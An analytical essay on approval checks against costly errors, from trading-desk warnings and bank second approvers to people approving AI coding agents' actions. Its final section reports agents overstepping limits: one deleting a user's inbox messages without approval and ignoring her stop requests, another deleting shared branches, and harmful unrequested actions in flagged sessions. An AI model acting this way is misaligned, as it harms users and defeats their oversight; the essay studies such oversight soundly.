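The soft limit had to be below 5 per cent of listed shares, the level at which the exchange would query an order, which for J-Com meant 725 shares. It also had to be low enough for the broker to cover the resulting trades if the order proved to be a mistake. The group also wanted ordinary orders to cross the limit only occasionally. A small broker with large clients might need a limit so low that ordinary orders often crossed it, and its manager would then receive frequent requests.

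What the manager had to check depended on the business:

| Type of order | What the manager checks |
|---|---|
| Private client | Credit, shares issued, and the cash or securities already deposited |
| Institutional client | Credit and shares issued |
| The firm's own trading | Risk of the position and shares issued |

The number of shares issued, which Mizuho's warning left out, appears in every row.

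As an extra safeguard for private clients, brokers would normally collect the cash or shares before accepting an order, so a client who had deposited one share could not sell 610,000 by mistake. Institutions usually keep their assets at other banks, so the group saw no practical way to extend this rule to them and relied on order limits instead.

For a stock that had not yet traded, firms were to calculate an order's value from the offering price or the displayed bid. Brokers without their own order software could have one person take a client's order and another enter it, with the two confirming the details. The group also asked firms to guard against mistakes in the approval step, since managers can also press the wrong button.

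Managers would need enough knowledge and experience to judge an order, staff would receive training, and each firm would regularly check whether people followed the rules. These measures dealt with the manual going unread.

The group's limits would have required the manager's approval based on an order's size, so a warning about price alone, like the one at Mizuho, could still have gone only to the person who triggered it.

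The group also looked at why price and quantity were so easy to confuse. Japanese exchanges used nine different trading units, and share prices varied widely, so an order for one share at ¥610,000 was normal. The group favoured a single trading unit and a narrower range of share prices, which would make a swapped order look strange to the person typing it even without a warning.

If each warning needed a manager's approval and each approval took two minutes, the tight limit in the earlier worked example would require 334 hours of a manager's time and the loose limit less than four. The working group's proposals are a sensible response to the J-Com error, but the group published no estimate of how many approvals its scheme would require and no test of whether managers would catch mistakes.

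### Goldman Sachs: the wrong people lift the blocks

Goldman Sachs's error of 20 August 2013 began in software, not with a typing mistake. Automatic blocks then worked as intended, but staff removed them.

Goldman kept a stock of conditional options orders, which it called axes. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, these were supposed to stay inside Goldman's matching system until a suitable customer order arrived. A configuration error turned them into live orders. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, all priced at US$1.

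*Bridging the Week* (2015), a newsletter from the law firm Katten Muchin Rosenman, traces the error to an employee who did not fully understand how orders would flow through the new system. Nobody adequately reviewed the work before it went live.

Goldman's circuit breakers automatically blocked outgoing options messages once their rate passed a set level. The surge of orders triggered these blocks, and an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, then lifted several of them by hand. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), the employee did this because they believed they had the authority and no one objected.

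ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without notifying Mission Control, and that the employee did not get authorisation from the options traders. The person with the power to lift the blocks therefore did not know the most likely reason for them, and the traders, who might have recognised the orders as wrong, took no part in the decision.

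SEC Actions reports that control staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, even though by the opening Goldman had already stopped creating the orders and begun to cancel those it had sent.

A block that trips again soon after someone lifts it is stronger evidence of a fault than a single trip. Staff who think the threshold is too sensitive may conclude the opposite and lift the block faster each time. A firm could prevent this by letting support staff lift a block once and requiring the cause to be known before anyone lifts it again.

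Exchanges executed about 1.5 million options contracts within minutes of the market opening. Goldman lost US$38m and could have lost US$500m if exchanges had not cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. It paid a US$7m penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Tighter price checks could also have helped. The SEC found that Goldman's were unreasonably wide before the market opened. Limits like those Goldman used during regular trading would have stopped thousands of the US$1 orders, so Mission Control would have had fewer to let through.

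Goldman had policies on lifting the blocks, but the SEC found that the firm had not distributed them properly and that the staff responsible did not fully understand them. In its newsletter, Katten Muchin Rosenman suggests that if Goldman had not settled, it would have argued that its procedures were reasonable and that a few employees had failed to follow them. The law firm also complains that regulators judge procedures in hindsight after a conspicuous failure.

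Hindsight is a fair worry when a regulator criticises the level of a limit, because setting the level involves a trade-off. The worry is less persuasive when the criticism is that staff did not know who may lift a block, because a firm can check this beforehand by asking them. The Tokyo court had reasoned similarly when it counted Mizuho's unread manual against the firm.

### Trader, support desk or manager

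| | Person who placed the order | Support staff | Manager or delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mizuho, 2005 | Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Japanese proposals, 2006 |
| Knows what the order was meant to be | Yes | Only by asking | Only by asking or reading the instruction |
| Likely to share the original misunderstanding | Yes | No | Less likely |
| Delay to a correct order | Seconds | Minutes if they investigate | Depends on the manager's availability |
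| Evidence | A failure | A failure | A proposal without a test |

The person who places an order is best able to check a warning against the client's instruction, and can do so in seconds. But someone who has just typed an order usually believes it is correct, so a warning helps only if it makes them doubt the order. Citigroup's trader was in this position and had a button to override the warning. Letting people override their own warnings therefore suits cases where the flagged order is often genuine and would do limited damage if wrong.

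Support staff do not share the trader's belief, but at Goldman they also lacked the trader's knowledge. Letting them lift a block makes sense if they must first ask the trading desk what caused it and get an answer. The Goldman employee treated a lack of objections as permission. If the rule had required a named trader's consent, the block would have stayed in place until somebody replied.

A manager can be independent and know enough to question an order. Under the Japanese proposals, however, the manager works in the department that handles the order and may be as keen as the trader to complete it. The manager also starts with the order on the screen, which contains the mistake, so to check it properly he or she must compare it with the client's instruction or an outside figure such as the number of shares issued.

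The cases cannot show which arrangement lets the fewest mistakes through, because regulators and courts examine failures, and nobody has counted the mistakes that employees caught by reading warnings on their own orders. Comparing the losses doesn't help either, because their size also depended on how the trades were handled afterward. US exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's trades, while Mizuho's trades stood and the parties settled them in cash because the shares did not exist.

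A firm could use more than one threshold to combine self-override, which ESMA accepts for soft limits, with the manager's approval that the Japanese group wanted. For a stock like J-Com, it might let employees dismiss warnings on orders above 100 shares, require a manager's approval above 500 and refuse anything above 4,000. These limits would have blocked the J-Com order and sent an order for 1,000 shares to a manager. But an employee who typed 300 instead of 30 would still be the only person to see the warning.

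## When a second person has to approve

A second approver is someone other than the person who entered an instruction, and the firm requires their consent before carrying it out. The Japanese plan to let only managers release large orders relied on such approvers, and banks have long used them for large payments. In 2021 a US court examined a payment that three people at Citigroup had agreed to but misunderstood.

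### Revlon: three people with the same wrong belief

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking arm, was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them US$7.8m in interest. It also sent the entire outstanding principal, nearly US$900m, from its own account, according to *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank*, a summary of the case by the law firm Herrick.

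Judge Jesse Furman reconstructed the approvals in his February 2021 decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay only the interest, so staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then directed the principal to a "wash account", which keeps money inside the bank.

To keep the principal from going out to the lenders, the staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND". The bank's manual listed all three, but the staff filled in only "PRINCIPAL", so the principal went out.

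Citibank required three people to agree to a payment of this kind. An employee of Wipro, a contractor in India, entered the transaction, a Wipro colleague checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed, understandably given its name, that "PRINCIPAL" was the only field they needed.

The email asking for the manager's approval said that the principal was set to go to the wash account. He replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash," which repeated what the email had told him. Studying the screen carefully would not have changed his reply, because he would have judged the settings by the same wrong rule.

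When the Wipro colleague released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The message did not show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. The colleague expected US$7.8m to leave the bank, so the warning appeared to describe the correct payment, and he clicked "Yes".

This differs from the failures at Citigroup's trading desk and at Mizuho. The colleague could read the warning carefully, understand and believe it, and still have no reason to stop. If the message appeared on every outgoing wire, as its wording implies, it could not help anyone tell a mistaken payment from a correct one.

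A message that the bank was about to send out roughly US$900m would have been much more useful. The three people misunderstood the software settings that Citibank had asked them to check, but they all knew how much the lenders should receive, so they could have quickly seen that the amount was wrong.

A routine review revealed the discrepancy the next day. Staff at first suspected a software fault, which suggests they were sure they had filled in the form correctly.

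Furman ruled that ten asset managers could keep about US$500m. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022 because the debt was not due for another three years when Citigroup sent the money (Insurance Journal, *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer*, 2022).

### The arithmetic of independent checks

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that an error one of them misses is no more likely than any other to escape the other, the share that gets past both is:

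0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

A third independent reviewer would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. But if the second reviewer copies the first one's decision, the pair still miss 10 per cent.

Most real reviewers fall between these extremes. Let *p* be the share of errors that a reviewer misses when checking properly, and *c* the share of cases in which the second reviewer copies the first. Then:

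share missed by both = *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*)

The table applies this formula to 1,000 errors, with *p* at 10 per cent.

| How often the second reviewer copies | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 |
| 10% of cases | 19 |
| 50% of cases | 55 |
| 90% of cases | 91 |
| Always | 100 |

A reviewer who copies one verdict in ten lets through almost twice as many errors as one who never copies.

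Reviewers can also miss the same errors without copying or speaking to each other. Suppose that 8 of every 100 errors come from a misunderstanding that everyone in the department shares, so no reviewer there can see them. Each reviewer misses those 8 and 2 of the other 92, which is again 10 per cent. Two reviewers working in separate rooms will still both miss just over 8 per cent, and adding a third will barely reduce that. The Revlon payment was an error of this kind, so a fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed to it too.

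Each reviewer may also check less carefully because somebody else is checking. If this raises each person's miss rate from 10 to 30 per cent, two fully independent reviewers will together miss 9 per cent of errors, barely fewer than the 10 per cent one careful person would miss alone. If each person's miss rate rises above about 32 per cent, the pair will miss more than that one person would.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

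Reviewers who look at the same screen depend on what it shows. In April 2018 an employee of Samsung Securities, a South Korean broker, was entering a dividend for colleagues who owned the company's shares and typed 1,000 shares per share held instead of 1,000 won. The firm credited staff with about 2.8 billion nonexistent shares, worth some 112 trillion won, according to iNews24's report of the final court ruling (2026).

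South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service inspected the firm and reported in May 2018 that a team manager had approved the entry without noticing the mistake. The same screen handled both cash and share dividends. The figure, 1,000, was correct and only the unit was wrong, so a manager who compared the number with the instruction would have found a match.

*Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018), from South Korea's Financial Services Commission, proposed remedies that did not rely on managers being more attentive. The commission told brokers to handle cash and share dividends in separate systems and to pay cash dividends through banks. It also wanted a cap on any share transfer that involved manual work. Its example was a cap of 6 billion won, and the mistaken entry was worth almost 19,000 times that amount.

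Samsung Securities also reports that it began using a council from several departments, including compliance and information technology, to inspect new or changed work before it starts. The council met 53 times in 2019, up from 13 the year before. Such a council can object to a confusing form once, when a department proposes it, whereas a manager who approves individual entries has to deal with the confusion every time.

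Some approvals fail without a shared misunderstanding. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with US$81tn when it meant to credit US$280, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025. An employee entered the payment by hand on a rarely used backup screen and did not delete the 15 zeros prefilled in the amount field. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error.

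The official could have seen that US$81tn was wrong without knowing the software's fields. The official may not have looked at the amount, or the screen may have made it hard to read. It is unclear from the public account which happened. Staff rarely used this screen, so they had little chance to become habituated to it, although the official could still have been habituated to approving payments in general.

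A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after Citigroup posted it, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry, and no money left the bank. That employee was looking at a different figure from the two who had missed the error. Citigroup's trader had found the 2022 error in the same way.

Trust in a colleague can weaken a check too. A reviewer who has approved a careful colleague's work many times has good reason to expect the next entry to be correct, so a quick glance seems enough. If the colleague also explains what the entry does, as in the email about the Revlon payment, the reviewer is likely to look for signs that the explanation is right. A junior reviewer may also hesitate to question a manager's entry.

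Time pressure has a similar effect. An approver who spends six minutes on each of 60 daily requests needs six hours a day. With only one hour, the approver can either refuse most of the requests or spend a minute on each, which is often just long enough to confirm that the form is complete.

### What studies of double checking found

Hospitals are the best place to look for evidence, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The results are mixed. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020) and found too little good evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

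An Australian trial on wards for elderly patients did find a benefit from using two nurses. Kruse, Johnson and colleagues reported in *Administering Non-Restricted Medications in Hospital* (1992) that the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the drugs and 2.12 when two did, a fall of 29 per cent.

An independent reviewer with a 10 per cent miss rate would produce a 90 per cent fall, far more than the 29 per cent in the trial. The formula above gives a 29 per cent fall if the second nurse copied the first about two-thirds of the time. The trial cannot show that the nurses did this, since the second nurse might have checked every dose independently and missed most of the errors.

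For *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and recorded how they carried out double checks. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses.

| What happened when the hospital required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both nurses checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
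| One nurse gave the other information that could influence the check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| The check was incomplete or did not take place | 231 | 6.5% |

Almost every nurse followed the rule to some extent, but only one check in a hundred was independent. The researchers found no significant difference in errors between doses with a required double check and those without a complete one. The estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of an error to more than a doubling. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about how well independent checking works.

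For the other 1,577 doses, the nurses could decide whether to ask a colleague for a check. They did so about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Nurses may look more carefully when a colleague asks for help with a particular dose than when they have to check nearly everything. But the comparison was not randomised, and the nurses who asked for help may have been more careful to begin with.

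An experiment with planted errors gives stronger support for having a second person check. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass, Elder and colleagues had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient. One drug came in the wrong vial, and the dose of another was wrong for the patient's weight.

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check | Expected from two independent single checks |
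|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |
| Wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 17% |

The last column applies the earlier arithmetic to the single-check results. The nurses with a double check did better than expected if their checks were independent, perhaps because talking to each other prompted them to look again. With so few pairs, the difference could also be chance, and the result for the dose was too imprecise to rule out no effect. People in a simulation also tend to expect something to go wrong, unlike a nurse on an ordinary shift.

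Two-thirds of the nurses with a double check still missed the wrong dose. Reading a vial's label is easy, but to find the wrong dose, a nurse had to recalculate the dose using the patient's weight. Similarly, a second approver at a bank can read a form without working out what approving it will do.

The method of checking can matter more than the number of checkers. *Preventing Human Error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) reports an experiment in which 195 students copied data from paper into a computer. Some checked their work by comparing the screen with the paper. Others typed everything a second time, and the software highlighted any differences. Students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed the data twice, and did not do significantly better than students who made no check.

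Each student worked alone, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding a second person. Its results suggest, though, that reading a colleague's entry on a screen is a weak way for an approver to check it.

### When a second approver is worth having

Published cases probably make second approval look worse than it is, because mistakes caught in time rarely become public. The same is true when traders check their own orders. The Revlon payment shows that three approvals can fail together, but not how many other mistakes they had stopped.

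Second approval is also cheap compared with the largest errors. Westbrook and colleagues found that each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes. If staff time costs US$300 an hour, as in the earlier example of a trader's checks, each double check costs US$32, and checking a million payments costs US$32m. A bank that makes a million very large payments would recover that cost by preventing a single US$100m loss, but a bank that makes a million payments of a few hundred dollars each almost certainly would not recover it.

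Requiring a second approver also guards against theft, because an employee who can't release a payment alone needs an accomplice or a careless approver to steal from the firm. This may justify the rule even where it catches few mistakes, although a firm should not then count it as a safeguard against them.

The benefit also depends on how many requests the approver receives, because a badly calibrated warning mostly gives a second person the same reason to stop reading. In the earlier example of a million orders, the loose soft limit flagged 14 errors and traders let about 3 of them through, along with 100 good orders. A manager who had to approve these 103 orders and properly checked 80 per cent of them would stop about 2 more errors in under three hours. Under the tight limit, the manager would receive about 10,000 requests. A manager who became as inattentive as the traders and checked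 only 10 per cent would also stop about 2 errors, but would need 33 hours.

A firm could protect the approver's independence by having him or her enter the expected result from the client's instruction before seeing the colleague's work. The software could then compare that entry with the result of the colleague's work. For the Revlon payment, the manager would have entered US$7.8m as the amount due to leave the bank, and Flexcube would have calculated about US$900m. The mismatch would have been visible even to someone who didn't know what "FRONT" and "FUND" meant.

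The approver has to enter the right figure, though. At Samsung Securities, the dividend was about 2.8 billion won, and the mistake created about 2.8 billion shares. A manager who typed the expected total without a unit would have entered 2.8 billion, which matched the number of shares. The check would have caught the mistake only if the software had shown the shares' value in won, which was 112 trillion.

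Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a similar mistake in February 2026, when it meant to give customers 620,000 won in a promotion. It credited them with 620,000 bitcoins instead and later paid them about 2.5 billion won in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

The authorities' remedy was more frequent reconciliation, in which an exchange compares the coins recorded in its books with the coins it holds. An inspection after the error found that three exchanges reconciled only once a day (채, 2026, *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*). By October, all five exchanges that trade in won had cut the interval to five minutes or less (임, 2026, *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소*).

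Reconciling the books against the exchange's coins is often a more independent check than a second signature, because a mistaken entry does not change how many coins the exchange holds. However, it finds errors only after they happen. If errors happen at random times, a daily comparison finds them after 12 hours on average, and a comparison every five minutes finds them after two and a half minutes.

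| Mistake | What staff meant to enter | What the system recorded | A figure that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Securities, 2018 | 1,000 won per share | 1,000 shares per share | Total value in won |
| Revlon, 2020 | US$7.8m to lenders | About US$900m to lenders | Total leaving the bank |
| Citigroup credit, 2024 | US$280 | US$81tn | The bank's account balances |
| Bithumb, 2026 | 620,000 won | 620,000 bitcoins | Coins the exchange held |

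Software could check every figure in the last column against a limit before anyone gave approval. The approver would then be left with the errors a limit cannot catch, such as a normal-sized payment to the wrong client. To find those, the approver has to read the original instruction. A firm can test whether approvers do this by occasionally sending them a harmless request that contradicts the instruction.

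## How people approve the actions of AI agents

A person who answers an AI agent's approval prompt is a kind of second approver. The agent proposes an action, and its software holds the action until the person decides whether it goes ahead. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

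### From proposed action to answer

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent wants to run the project's tests to check its work. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens in Manual mode, in which the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the internet:

1. The agent writes a command. In this case it is "npm test", which runs whatever test program the project specifies.
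2. Claude Code compares the command with any rules the user has set. A "deny" rule blocks a command, an "ask" rule calls for a prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the command run. If rules conflict, deny beats ask and ask beats allow.
3. If no rule applies, and the command is not on a built-in list of those that only read information, the agent pauses and a prompt appears. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and the question "Do you want to proceed?"
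4. The developer chooses one of four answers.

| Answer | What follows |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once. |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test * | The command runs, and Claude Code saves a rule allowing similar commands in that project, including in later sessions. |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and from then on a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. |
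| No | The command does not run and the agent stops. If the developer adds a reason, the agent receives it and carries on working. |

The asterisk in the second answer stands for any text, so the rule also covers test commands with other options attached. A broader rule that allows "git *" covers everything the agent might do with Git, the program that stores a project's version history. Citigroup's "Override soft warnings" button dismissed hundreds of warnings at once, all about orders that already existed, whereas a standing approval also covers commands the agent has not yet written.

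According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can read and edit the project's files but cannot reach the internet. It asks for approval to edit files elsewhere, use the network, or carry out any connected-tool action that the tool's maker has labelled destructive. Users can turn the prompts off altogether.

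The trigger for a prompt affects how much a person can learn from seeing it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, routine commands trigger prompts, so a prompt is almost no evidence of danger, like the confirmation dialog that some trading systems show for every order. A Codex prompt is closer to a soft limit, because it appears when the agent reaches a boundary that most of its actions stay within.

Agents that operate websites and apps vary even more. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set browser permissions.

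Some agents also ask people to approve a plan before the work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and proposes changes. According to Anthropic, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with comments.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 per cent. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period its figure covers, so the difference may not be a real increase.

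Users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, since plans are written in ordinary language and developers see few of them. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, and a developer may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. The gap in rejection rates therefore overstates the difference in attention.

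Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff.

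Experienced users let agents run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code usage by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share was more than 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions, and the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

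Experienced users may have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble. But Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who disliked the agent had probably also stopped using it long before their 750th session. The higher interruption rate does not show that experienced users caught more harmful actions, because people can also interrupt just to add an instruction.

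As with overrides on a trading desk, a high approval rate is to be expected if most requests are harmless. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues followed 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. An automatic reviewer, which does not get bored, approved 713 of those 720, or 99 per cent, an even larger share than Claude Code's users approved.

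In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything in ordinary use and still stop most harmful actions. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its own automatic reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, close to the rejection rate among Claude Code's users.

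### How often people catch a harmful action

If one request in 100 were harmful, users who rejected three in 100 could be stopping every harmful action or none. To find out, researchers need to know in advance which requests are harmful, and the simplest way is to plant a harmful request themselves.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

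Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject about 3 per cent of all prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, the danger of a command made hardly any difference to their answers late in a session.

This is the most direct evidence so far that people approve agents' actions without reading them, and the decline resembles the one in the repeated-dialog experiments. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers, which would exaggerate the effect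 of repetition. Anthropic also published the result while explaining why it was replacing manual approval as the default.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

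Several differences could explain why the participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. They also had only 18 decisions to make and no other work to do.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The table shows how often people in each group approved an unrequested action when a prompt appeared.

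| Unrequested action | Approved every action individually | Set standing rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add US$12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a US$25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
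| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

People who set rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but were less strict about those they saw. This counts against the idea that reducing the number of prompts is enough to make people careful. Part of the gap arises because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who answered those prompts were more permissive. But the group also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, even counting those that "never" rules stopped, so this cannot explain the whole gap. Perhaps they felt that the system had already screened what reached them, although Yan did not test this. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules.

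Some approvals in this experiment were not mistakes. Yan counted an action as unrequested if the task did not require it, even if the participant wanted it. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, probably because they thought it was a good idea. That does not explain why Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help them find its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions. It displays screenshots and a running log of its steps. One of the 12 participants in the first study believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two. Ten of the 12 attempts to compare the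 prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets ended with a wrong answer.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, which is a reason not to judge a display by how much people like it.

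### What approvers report, and how they change

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permissions. In the survey, where people could choose more than one answer, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

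But about three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do as they say, skimming the rest may be a sensible use of limited attention, though it fails when a harmful command looks routine.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Thirty-six per cent did so for access to the internet or outside services, and 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

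Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Code review can miss a harmful action because the action may leave no trace in the code. For example, if an agent sends a password to an outside server while fixing a bug, the finished fix may look flawless.

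Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70 per cent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did in case heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Training that only tells staff about past incidents may therefore do little. Developers who read a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review.

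These are self-reports from volunteers who do not represent all developers, and they may be too favourable. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), a study of how people oversee agents, found in its 12-person first stage that users could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it as it happened.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined records of 11,429 actual reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes proposed by AI agents in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their experience. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

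Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern better than well-founded trust does. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers approve it more readily and find less to comment on. The researchers did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Even the later approval rate is far below the 97 per cent for permission prompts, which suggests that people who set aside time to review finished work do sometimes withhold approval.

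Later review can make up for some inattention at the approval prompt. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and checked the results. A developer who approves an edit without reading it may catch a mistake an hour later. But checking later does not protect against an action that takes effect at once and cannot be undone.

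### Permission that covers more than the user meant

Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without her approval and did not stop when she told it to. The agent could do this because it already had access to the inbox, and her instruction to the AI model did not restrict that access. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code likewise explains that written instructions influence what the agent tries to do, but only the permission rules control what the software allows.

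An approval can also be genuine but too vague. In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of harmful actions by its agents, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. In the example Anthropic adapted from its log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The user has agreed to some deletion, but may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic does not report whether anyone also approved the delete command at a prompt.

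Harmful actions do get through under manual approval. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Deleting records from a live company database, for example, counts as serious. The rate among all sessions would be much lower if the safety systems mainly flag suspicious ones. The figures also do not separate actions that a person had just approved from those that an earlier "don't ask again" allowed.

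### How an agent's approver differs from a trader

| | Trader who sees a warning | Person who sees an agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instruction | Usually the trader | The agent |
| What to compare it with | The intended size or price | A goal, such as fixing a bug |
| Why the message appeared | The order crossed a threshold | The action is of a certain type, or would leave the sandbox |
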